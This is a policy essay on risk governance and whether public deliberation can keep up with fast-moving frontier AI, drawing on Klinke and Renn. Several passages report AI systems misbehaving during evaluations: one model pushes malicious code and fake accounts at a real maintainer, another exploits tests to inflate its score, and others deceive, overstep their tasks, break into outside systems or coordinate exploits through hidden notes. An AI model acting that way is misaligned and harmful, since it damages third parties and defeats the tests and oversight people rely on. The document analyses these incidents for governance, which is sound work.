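# Time Pressure and Public Deliberation in the Governance of Fast-Moving AI

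## Why disputed risks are referred to public deliberation

Risk governance is the study of how societies decide which risks to accept, reduce or forbid, and who takes part in deciding. Its older subjects include chemicals, nuclear power and food, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. In much of this work, scientists estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a public authority sets a limit. But for some risks, well-informed people disagree about what the same findings mean, or about what is worth giving up to reduce the risk. The usual advice is then for affected groups and ordinary citizens to deliberate with the experts before an authority decides.

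The advice to refer disputed risks to public deliberation assumes there is time to follow it. Public deliberation is slow, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) release new models within months. Whether a society could shorten the deliberation, move it to another point or do without it depends on what it is for.

### Three challenges and three strategies

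The social scientists Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn offer an influential answer. Renn also wrote the 2005 white paper that first set out the framework of the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body that publishes guidance on emerging risks. Klinke and Renn sort risks by what makes them hard to manage. Some are easy to manage. Seat belts, for example, reduce a well-understood danger at little cost and hardly anyone objects to them, so agency staff can handle the matter with statistics and cost-benefit analysis. The other risks involve some mixture of complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity.

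*Inclusive Resilience* (Renn, 2016) defines complexity as the difficulty of tracing and measuring the links between many possible causes and a particular harm. An oil platform has so many interacting devices that an accident can start in many ways, but engineers can model most of them beforehand. A risk-based strategy ("risk-informed" in the paper) suits such cases. Experts pool what they know about causes, resolve their disagreements where they can, and advise on how much protection to provide.

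Uncertainty means that nobody can accurately quantify the link between cause and effect. IRGC (2017) gives the example of new organisms released into the open environment before their impact has been fully assessed. If research cannot close the gap, or can do so only in the long run, Renn recommends a precaution-based strategy of containing the hazard, monitoring it, spreading the exposure or finding a substitute. Precaution here means a style of management rather than the legal instrument. Directly affected groups then join the experts to settle how large a safety margin the potential victims want and the potential beneficiaries will pay for.

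A risk is ambiguous when people legitimately disagree about what the evidence means or which values should decide how to treat the risk. Renn prescribes a discourse-based strategy for any highly ambiguous risk, however complex or uncertain it also is. In this strategy, experts, affected groups and the public hold structured discussions to seek consensus or compromise on how to manage the risk.

Researchers distinguish interpretative from normative ambiguity. Ambiguity is interpretative when people accept the same finding but disagree about what it shows, including whether it shows a harm at all. It is normative when they agree on what the finding shows but disagree about whether the risk is tolerable and what anyone should do about it. For example, a school's accident book might list twelve falls from the climbing frame in one term. If one parent thinks the frame is dangerous and another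 thinks the falls are a normal part of childhood, their dispute is interpretative. If both think the frame is somewhat dangerous but disagree about whether children should have it anyway, their dispute is normative. Ambiguity differs from uncertainty because better data can in principle reduce uncertainty, but another term of accident records would settle neither of these disputes.

According to IRGC, most risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, and a risk's character can change while authorities are still dealing with it. These labels therefore fit parts of a dispute better than whole risks. For example, it takes engineers rather than a citizen panel to work out how a platform catches fire, but their model cannot determine the terms on which a fishing village should accept living next to it. Renn adds that experts who meet to sort out a complex problem sometimes find more ambiguity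 in it than anyone expected.

### What the deliberation consists of

In Renn's account, public deliberation is meant to include people whom the risk affects only indirectly, as well as those it affects directly. They start with framing, discussing whether the issue is a problem of risk at all or a dispute about how people want to live. Renn's example is the debate over "designer babies", in which some opponents fear side effects while others reject the goal of improving human performance and would not be persuaded by a perfect safety record. The participants then have to agree on what the problem includes. Renn writes that without some agreement on this, there is hardly any chance of a common solution. Only then do they look for shared values, compare options, and argue about a fair distribution of benefits and burdens.

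Organisers can choose from several formats. An advisory committee brings representatives of interest groups, or a sample of ordinary consumers, into regular contact with an agency or a company. It is cheap and good at spotting conflicts early, though the officers of a consumer association may not share the views of the consumers they represent. A citizen panel consists of randomly selected people who hear evidence, question specialists and write recommendations. Large exercises run many panels of 20 to 25 people through the same programme, and if most panels reach similar conclusions, the organisers can reasonably infer what an informed public would want. However, only about 5 to 10 percent of the people selected usually agree to take part, which weakens this inference.

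In value-tree analysis, an analyst asks each group which criteria it would use to judge the options, then arranges the answers in a tree, from general values at the top to specific, checkable attributes at the bottom. One tree can include everyone's concerns because a group may give zero weight to any criterion it considers irrelevant. For a decision on releasing an AI model, one branch might cover how much the model helps people who defend computer networks, and another how much it helps attackers. The tree does not determine the decision, but the groups can use it to see which weights they disagree about and to compare proposals by the same criteria.

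Renn asks that deliberation produce a shared understanding of the situation and a way of justifying binding decisions that people regard as legitimate. Participants need not agree about the risk, but those who think it worth taking and those who do not should be willing to respect each other's views and build strategies that both can accept. This standard is demanding, and Renn sets no deadline for meeting it.

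### Why experts do not simply decide

Disputed risks are referred to public deliberation mainly because expertise cannot settle whose interests should count for more. Suppose analysts agree on how much a new AI model would help defenders find flaws in software and how much it would help attackers. A software company that patches its products every week and a hospital that runs ten-year-old machines may still want opposite decisions about the model, and further measurement would not resolve that conflict. Analysts who decided anyway would be relying on their own values, with more influence than other citizens have.

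Budish (2021) develops this point for AI in *AI's Risky Business*. He reviewed about 35 prominent sets of AI principles and found that about a third invoked risk management, but none adequately explained how to define or measure risk under uncertainty. He distinguishes an approach that considers only calculable risks from one that judges risk through social and political dialogue. He argues that AI governance should take the second approach, even though it is less predictable, because the greatest risks of AI involve contested human concepts such as fairness and justice. That emphasis was natural in 2021, but it fits the behaviour of frontier models less well, because a good part of that dispute is about technical evidence that lay people need help to read. The argument that lay people should help decide how to weigh trade-offs holds in both settings, but it does not give them authority over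 the measurements.

Disputed risks are also referred to public deliberation because the people who gain from a risky activity are often not the people it may harm. Those who may be harmed have a claim to be heard before someone else accepts the risk on their behalf, and they may know things that the experts do not. IRGC describes the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs that stocks were very low. When the signs returned in 1995, the authorities quickly imposed drastic quotas and involved the fishermen and the industry in the decision, although both stood to lose money in the short term. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. IRGC credits the combination of stock science and attention to the fishermen's concerns. One case cannot show how much each contributed, and the quotas alone might have saved the herring. But it does show that authorities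 can consult the affected parties and still act quickly when those parties already know the problem.

The last reason is acceptance, since people who had no part in a decision and distrust those who made it tend to go on fighting it. In the European dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops, according to IRGC, the public regarded the evidence companies submitted to register their products as suspect. More studies from the same companies were unlikely to help. This is the only one of the three reasons that amounts to a prediction, and so the only one experience could refute. People may still resist a decision reached through deliberation, or accept a quick one made by an authority they trust.

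The case for public deliberation leaves open how much power participants should have. Renn's scheme widens participation as disagreement deepens but leaves the decision with the responsible agency. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for the governance of language models, criticises "expertocracy", in which technical experts have the real influence and everyone else is consulted only symbolically. It scales participation to the size of the risk, with public comments and hearings for low risks, citizen panels and workshops for medium risks, and formal decision-making power, including vetoes, for high risks. A grave danger that everyone interprets the same way would therefore need little public discourse under Renn's scheme, but would call for formal public decision-making power under *The Last Vote*.

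### Frontier AI as an ambiguous risk

A test in July 2026 shows how experts can agree on a result and still disagree about it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the company Anthropic. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

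XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the investigations that AISI and Anthropic published on the same day in October. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they more often recognise a test. If they are recognising tests, their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do outside one.

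A related difficulty is that Mythos 5's written reasoning frequently included the claim that its targets were simulated. On a lenient reading, the episode was therefore an artefact of the test, in which a model told to attack a fake network mistook a real person for part of the simulation. AISI's first report gave this reading some support. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* cites the report's advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", because the design of the evaluation had encouraged the behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the lenient reading in the later and fuller AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In their replications, the model's grounds for thinking people were simulated were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where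 it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that the targets are simulated.

Further experiments could resolve part of the dispute by showing how far awareness of a test changes a model's conduct, and AISI's replications have already weakened the lenient reading. But people also disagree about how heavily misconduct in a suspected simulation should count against a model. That depends on the standard of proof, and people who fear different errors will set that standard differently.

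A numerical result can also depend on how researchers choose to score it. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, here one half. Task length is measured by the time skilled humans take. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it drops them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The same runs therefore produce estimates that differ more than twentyfold. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) urges readers of AI safety evaluations to ask what the researchers measured and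 which claims the measurement supports. Those questions would clear up much confusion, but they would not settle what anyone ought to do about the result.

That normative dispute was visible in September 2026. Early in the month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had paused a month before because the model triggered safety protocols. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reports that the release came with a warning about how good the model was at breaking into systems. At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved more prone to deception and to overstepping its task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts the test results and agrees with the cancellation, but objects that a private company made the decision alone, which is a question of authority that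 testing the model cannot settle.

Specialists concede that they lack an agreed standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk for frontier AI systems and how to trade competing aims against each other when many effects are hard to quantify. It includes affected members of the public among those who should define acceptable risk, but for the trade-offs it names only developers, decision theorists, ethicists and risk managers. By the argument about weights, excluding the public from the trade-offs is the wrong way to save time, because outsiders have their strongest claim to a say in those decisions.

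### Paralysis and irrelevance

A discourse-based strategy can fail in two ways that matter when a technology moves fast. One is paralysis, in which no decision is reached, or an interim restriction stays in force because nobody can agree to lift it. The European dispute over GM crops came close to this. The European Commission began with a precautionary approach, but the two sides did not converge. Only in 2015, according to IRGC, did a directive allow member states to restrict or ban on their own territory crops that the EU had authorised.

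A decision fails through irrelevance when it comes after events or other actors have settled the matter, or when the technology it concerns has since changed. In the 1970s, regulators closed the North Sea herring fishery only after the stock had collapsed. Neglect caused that delay, but a conscientious public process that ran too long would have left the fishermen in the same position. With AI, the technology under discussion can also change before a decision is made. A citizen panel that convened in early September 2026 to consider GPT-6 Astra would have learned before the end of the month that OpenAI had built, tested and cancelled a successor.

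Protecting against one failure tends to invite the other. A restriction that pauses the technology during deliberation guards against irrelevance, but gives those who favor the restriction a reason to prolong the discussion. A firm deadline guards against paralysis, but can force a decision before participants understand what they disagree about. Vetoes like those *The Last Vote* proposes for high-risk uses make the problem more acute, because the effect of a deadlock then depends on what the law allows in the meantime. A deadlock makes deliberation irrelevant if the developer may proceed until everyone agrees, and leads to paralysis if the developer must wait.

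## The argument that deliberation will come too late

Irrelevance would be a minor worry if public deliberation usually ended before anything important had changed. A common argument in AI policy holds that it often will not. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Settling a dispute about values takes some minimum time, because people have to hear the evidence, understand one another and look for terms that both sides can accept.
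2. Within that time, AI capabilities change, and so do the commitments that companies, governments and users build on them.
3. Some of those changes are costly to reverse.
4. While nobody else has decided, developers decide by default, because they may release whatever the law does not forbid.

Conclusion: for some decisions about AI, a discourse-based strategy fails by its own standard, which is a collective choice that people regard as legitimate.

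The phrase "by its own standard" refers to Renn's view that deliberation should justify binding decisions. If a discussion ends after a developer's choice has become too expensive to undo, the participants can comment on the choice but no longer decide it. This problem is harder for supporters of deliberation to dismiss than inefficiency, since they never promised efficiency.

The premises also have to be true of the same decision. Even if some AI decisions are urgent and some are irreversible, it doesn't follow that any are both. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model) in three months, and a citizen panel on the subject would need nine. The panel would report six months after publication, too late to affect the outcome. If the developer instead kept the weights and sold access through its own servers,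 the panel would still take nine months, but the developer could withdraw or restrict the model when the panel reported. The decision window, the period in which a decision can still change the outcome without unacceptable expense or disruption, closes at publication in the first case and stays open much longer in the second.

### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source of this argument is a dilemma that David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, firms and users have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted societies to learn by trial and error, with flexible designs and many separate decision-makers, so that mistakes stay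 easy to correct. He did not conclude that governments should forbid whatever they cannot foresee.

The pacing problem is the tendency of a technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. In a well-known formulation, Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The policy analyst Adam Thierer regards the Collingridge dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem, with a hint that governments should step in early. But a technology can have one problem without the other. A phone app may change every week and remain easy to control, because its maker can change it back. A motorway network changes slowly but is very hard to move once towns have grown up around it. The argument that deliberation will come too late depends on both rapid change, which makes rules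 out of date, and entrenchment, which makes them hard to apply.

Planners call a problem wicked when people cannot agree even on what the problem is. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), a paper about climate change by Kelly Levin and three colleagues, describes a harder kind. In a super wicked problem, time is also running out, those who cause the problem are among those trying to solve it, central authority is weak or missing, and governments keep leaving the burden to the future. AI developers do both create dangerous models and offer to control them, but the deadline fits AI less well. Greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere will keep warming the planet whatever anyone decides, whereas people choose how fast to develop AI and could slow down.

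The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an evidence dilemma (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Policymakers who act early on weak evidence may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. According to the report, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Rules can also become outdated, and the report gives the example of those that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold.

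The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma both concern uncertainty, a shortage of knowledge that usually eases over time. Waiting is a worse response to ambiguity, because disagreement about values may persist. But people can start discussing their values before the evidence is complete, so the discussion can begin earlier than proponents of the argument tend to assume.

### A gap in Klinke and Renn

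In *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (2002), Klinke and Renn advise authorities on what to do about uncertainty when the public or events demand action before enough is known. They recommend the precaution-based strategy, with steps small enough to allow a retreat. They give no matching advice about what an authority should do if it faces a demand for action while discourse about an ambiguous risk is still going on.

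Klinke and Renn's choice of examples may explain the omission, because they recommend discourse mainly for two classes of risk that an authority can take its time over. They name these classes after figures from Greek myth. Cassandra risks, such as gradual climate change, do great damage, but so long after the cause that people are slow to take them seriously, and discourse is meant to raise concern about them. Medusa risks, such as electromagnetic fields, frighten many people although experts consider the danger small, and here discourse is meant to rebuild trust.

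Containing the technology until the discussion is over, as in the precautionary strategy, would allow time for deliberation but favour one of the parties. It would be in the spirit of the theory, since most ambiguous risks are also uncertain. But if people disagree about whether a model's benefits justify its dangers, withholding the model gives the cautious side what it wants for as long as the talks last, just as releasing it would favour the other side. Both sides might accept containment under uncertainty as a way of finding out who is right, but under normative ambiguity there may be nothing of that kind to find out. An interim rule then needs some other justification that people can accept before they agree about the risk.

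### How long a judgment about values lasts

Settling a dispute about values takes time, but society may not have to start again with every new model. People's values may well change more slowly than AI capabilities. If a citizens' assembly (a panel chosen to be broadly representative of the population) had concluded in 2024 that companies must not let AI agents attack people's systems without their consent, it would not have needed to meet again for each model released since. Its members could have spent a year on that judgment and still given useful guidance on models built after they met.

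However, AI produces situations that earlier deliberation did not cover. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the spread of AI companions and some of the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Other effects that many people had thought imminent, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not materialised when they wrote. They also recall predictions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. His account of the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded. An assembly meeting in 2021 would have had the same trouble, and might have reached sensible conclusions about election propaganda but none about lonely people who grow attached to a chatbot.

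A change in the stakes can also reopen a settled question. Someone who accepts a slightly higher risk of cyberattacks in return for much better defences may reject that trade if a new model helps attackers ten times as much, even if their values have not changed.

Some conclusions of public deliberation remain useful after a generation of AI models has been replaced. Those that settle what people owe one another, who should have a say, or which acts are unacceptable last longest, while those that balance changing quantities become outdated soonest. The argument that deliberation will come too late depends on disputes being about such balances, but many disputes about frontier AI also involve a good deal of disagreement about obligations, participation, and limits.

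### Fast capabilities and slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the best-known objection to the idea that AI changes society too fast for deliberation. *AI as Normal Technology*, their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which their guide restates, separates four processes that people often conflate. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person, team or firm deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. Diffusion may require firms to reorganise and laws and social norms to change, and these changes do not speed up merely because the models improve. Air traffic control, one of the guide's examples, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

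In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take place "over decades". If that is right, a citizen panel that takes a year is not slow. The guide adds that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold even if AI systems learn to improve themselves, because many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the systems. For the same reason, neither an impressive new model nor a disappointing one shows whether they are right.

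oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks their policy conclusions may be correct but objects to the reasoning. Effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, though it shows only that the early record cannot settle the matter. Figures for use are not decisive either. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and at least 700 million were using the leading systems every week by the time of the report. Across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, however, adoption probably remained below 10 percent. And someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has adopted AI without reorganising anything.

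A more serious difficulty is that harm can occur before deployment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes two incidents during testing. A contractor's error gave Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. At OpenAI, agents evaluating an unreleased model began in May to leave one another notes in an internal software repository, sharing partial exploits and dividing up the work. OpenAI's researchers traced the later breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to that activity. Slow diffusion could not have protected the outsiders affected, because the harm did not depend on customers adopting a product or firms changing how they worked.

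In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about speed concerns the labour market. They do not claim that slow diffusion makes AI safe. To address misuse, they argue for resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than a single barrier that keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. They warn that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Although they are among the people least inclined to panic about AI, they are therefore also arguing that the time to decide is running out.

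Their objection therefore holds for many questions. Societies have time to deliberate about employment and about how schools and offices should use AI, although they may waste it. They have much less time to deliberate about models that can break into computers, because one developer's test can cause the harm.

### What is hard to undo

Open-weight models are the clearest example of an irreversible change. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall a model's weights after release. Users can also remove safeguards from these models more easily than from models hosted on a company's servers, and can run them where nobody monitors their use. A panel that later concluded a release was a mistake could recommend defences against the model, but withdrawing it would no longer be possible.

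Other changes gradually become harder to reverse. A small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the services that depend on the model. If a hospital has built its appointment system around one model, its managers will have good reason to oppose a ban on it, even those who would have voted against adopting it. The government could still impose the ban, but the people involved in the decision now have different interests, and some of them have those interests only because the decision came late.

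However, much AI development is reversible. A company can quickly restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers, and OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer will sometimes give up a finished model. But OpenAI chose to cancel that model, and did so before release, when few outsiders can have depended on it. The example therefore doesn't show that the public could reverse a company's decision.

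Irreversibility also does not justify restriction in every case. The premise is true, but it applies to rules as well as to models. Bengio and colleagues list entrenching bad rules among the dangers of acting early. A hasty licensing law might create an agency, an industry of compliance consultants and a few licensed firms with an interest in keeping competitors out. A legislature would find this arrangement about as hard to undo as a popular product.

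### Who decides in the meantime

Developers can currently release most frontier models without government approval. Bengio and colleagues observe that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. Developers also know things that others do not, including how their models performed in internal tests, and leading companies have systems more capable than those the public can use. But competition limits their choices, because a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. If a company releases a model because of this pressure, it does so without anyone having judged the risk acceptable.

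The phrase "by default" needs some qualification, because tort, criminal and contract law already apply to AI companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and a growing number of state laws on chatbots and automated decisions. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and the state laws cover narrower subjects than the release of a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues add that injuries can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, which makes liability uncertain.

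Government officials, like developers, also make decisions before the public does. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow describes a Pentagon directive of January 2026 that requires the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Officials created this time pressure themselves. A discussion about whether the armed forces should use a particular model would have to finish within a month to make any difference.

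Developers usually decide while others are still deliberating, but this results from current law rather than from the nature of AI. A legislature could require developers to wait for permission if it would rather risk stalling development than risk deliberating too late to influence it.

### Who gains from a shortage of time

Even if every premise is true, there is reason to be wary of the argument, because people who accept it tend to give more power to whoever can act fastest. The political theorist William Scheuerman develops this worry in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004). Constitutions traditionally assign slow deliberation to legislatures and quick action to executives. As economic and social life speeds up, slow lawmaking looks outdated and power shifts to the executive. The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (English edition 2013), describes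 politics failing to keep pace with the economy and technology. In his account, people need more time to reach a common decision as a society becomes more diverse, while faster institutions leave them less. Rosa supports the claim that deliberation takes time, but he also shows what citizens lose when others use that claim against them.

Elaine Scarry's *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) is largely about nuclear weapons and concerns leaders' claims that there is no time to think. Scarry argues that such claims lead citizens to surrender decisions they have a right to make. She thinks speed and thought are compatible. A bystander can begin resuscitation within seconds because others worked out the procedure beforehand and taught it.

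American policy in the second half of 2026 supports much of this worry. In June, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for government review of frontier models. On 4 August, the White House met the leading AI companies, and those present agreed to the framework. According to Nolan, developers may voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The public therefore does not know the thresholds, or which "trusted partners" receive early access to the most powerful models. Critics who agree on little else objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what it contains. Thierer, from the other side, complained that the framework was in effect a licensing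 regime, made in private.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the agreement came out of a closed-door lunch between the president and technology executives. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their AI does not break into systems in unintended ways. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes a one-page document that formalises self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a means of enforcement. Two of the signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark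 Zuckerberg of Meta, called it a start.

The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has undertaken | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
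| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

This is quick compared with legislation, but the negotiators saved time partly by leaving out the difficult questions. Hardly anyone thinks that AI models should break into other people's computers, but people disagree about how strict the controls should be, how much danger is acceptable and whether development should slow down. The companies will largely answer those questions themselves, since the standards due in January are internal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's statement that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings,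 which is a weak commitment even for a voluntary agreement. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

A mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times gives some idea of who was missing. In it, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be good. Some of the 55 percent might have changed their minds during deliberation, after hearing the other side. But the published commitments include no slowdown, and the schedule has no public hearing or comment period. The White House could have asked for public comment, without delaying anything, during the four months between the signing and the deadline for minimum standards.

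On the day of the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of this argument. According to Duball, he said that technological advances and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. He may be right, but he leads the chamber that could have turned the report into law, and politicians who have not acted have an interest in believing that it is too late.

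Time may still be short, since people can profit from a real emergency, and the breaches of 2026 were real. Urgency also doesn't always serve those who want to press ahead. Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, appeals to the dangers too. But the critics of urgency give us a reason to ask where each deadline comes from, because officials can change a rule they wrote, such as the Pentagon's 30-day rule, while no one can make published weights private again.

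### The decisions for which the argument holds

The argument is strongest when a developer plans to openly release the weights of a model that could do serious harm. The developer can act within weeks, no later decision can recall the weights, and in the United States no federal body has to consent. Nolan's sources say the August framework appears to exclude open-weight models, so the releases that are hardest to reverse may receive the least review. If people disagree about such a release and begin to deliberate only when the developer announces it, they will almost certainly finish too late.

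The argument is weaker for a model of equal ability on a company's own servers. A late decision could still restrict the model, but it could not repair the harm already done, and restriction would become more disruptive as customers came to rely on the model. The argument is weaker still for the standards that companies adopt in January under the Accord. Companies can rewrite an internal standard, so a citizens' assembly that reported in the summer of 2027 could still improve it, provided someone had agreed to listen. The argument fails for most questions about AI and employment, because the changes that matter are likely to take longer than the deliberation.

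The argument that deliberation will come too late has to be made separately for each decision, with an estimate of how long deliberation would take and when the decision must be made. It therefore cannot support the general claim that AI moves too fast for democracy. Even where the argument succeeds, it gives no special authority to the people who decide in the public's place. If a published model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital had a claim to be heard before publication, and a lack of time did not weaken that claim.

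## How fast AI changes and how long deliberation takes

Whether deliberation finishes in time depends on how quickly the technology changes and how long the process lasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as advancing technically faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting it. But a government choosing between a five-week citizen panel and a year-long assembly needs to know how much faster, and for which kinds of AI.

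### The time horizon and its doubling time

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of the pace of frontier AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

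P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes completed roughly a third in every run, failed another third in every run, and had mixed results on the rest.

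By May 2026 the best models had outgrown METR's tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a revised set with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, citing The Information. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months for the period since 2019.

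Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, presumably because few professionals will spend weeks on a test. This makes the horizons less certain, but it may matter less for the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger testers.

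The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement. Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

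Evidence from ordinary work suggests the same. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI and Google's published figures on their internal AI use. Faisal reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, Naam's analysis gives a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and an employee's request differs from a test task with clear instructions. Still, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts, so the doubling time for everyday research work may be much longer than 3.6 months.

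Similarly, the acceleration Epoch AI detected in benchmark scores was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check answers automatically. For a citizen panel on AI hacking, 3.6 months is a reasonable planning figure because METR's tasks include cybersecurity. A panel on AI in social work or teaching probably has more time than the figure implies.

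### Whether progress is itself speeding up

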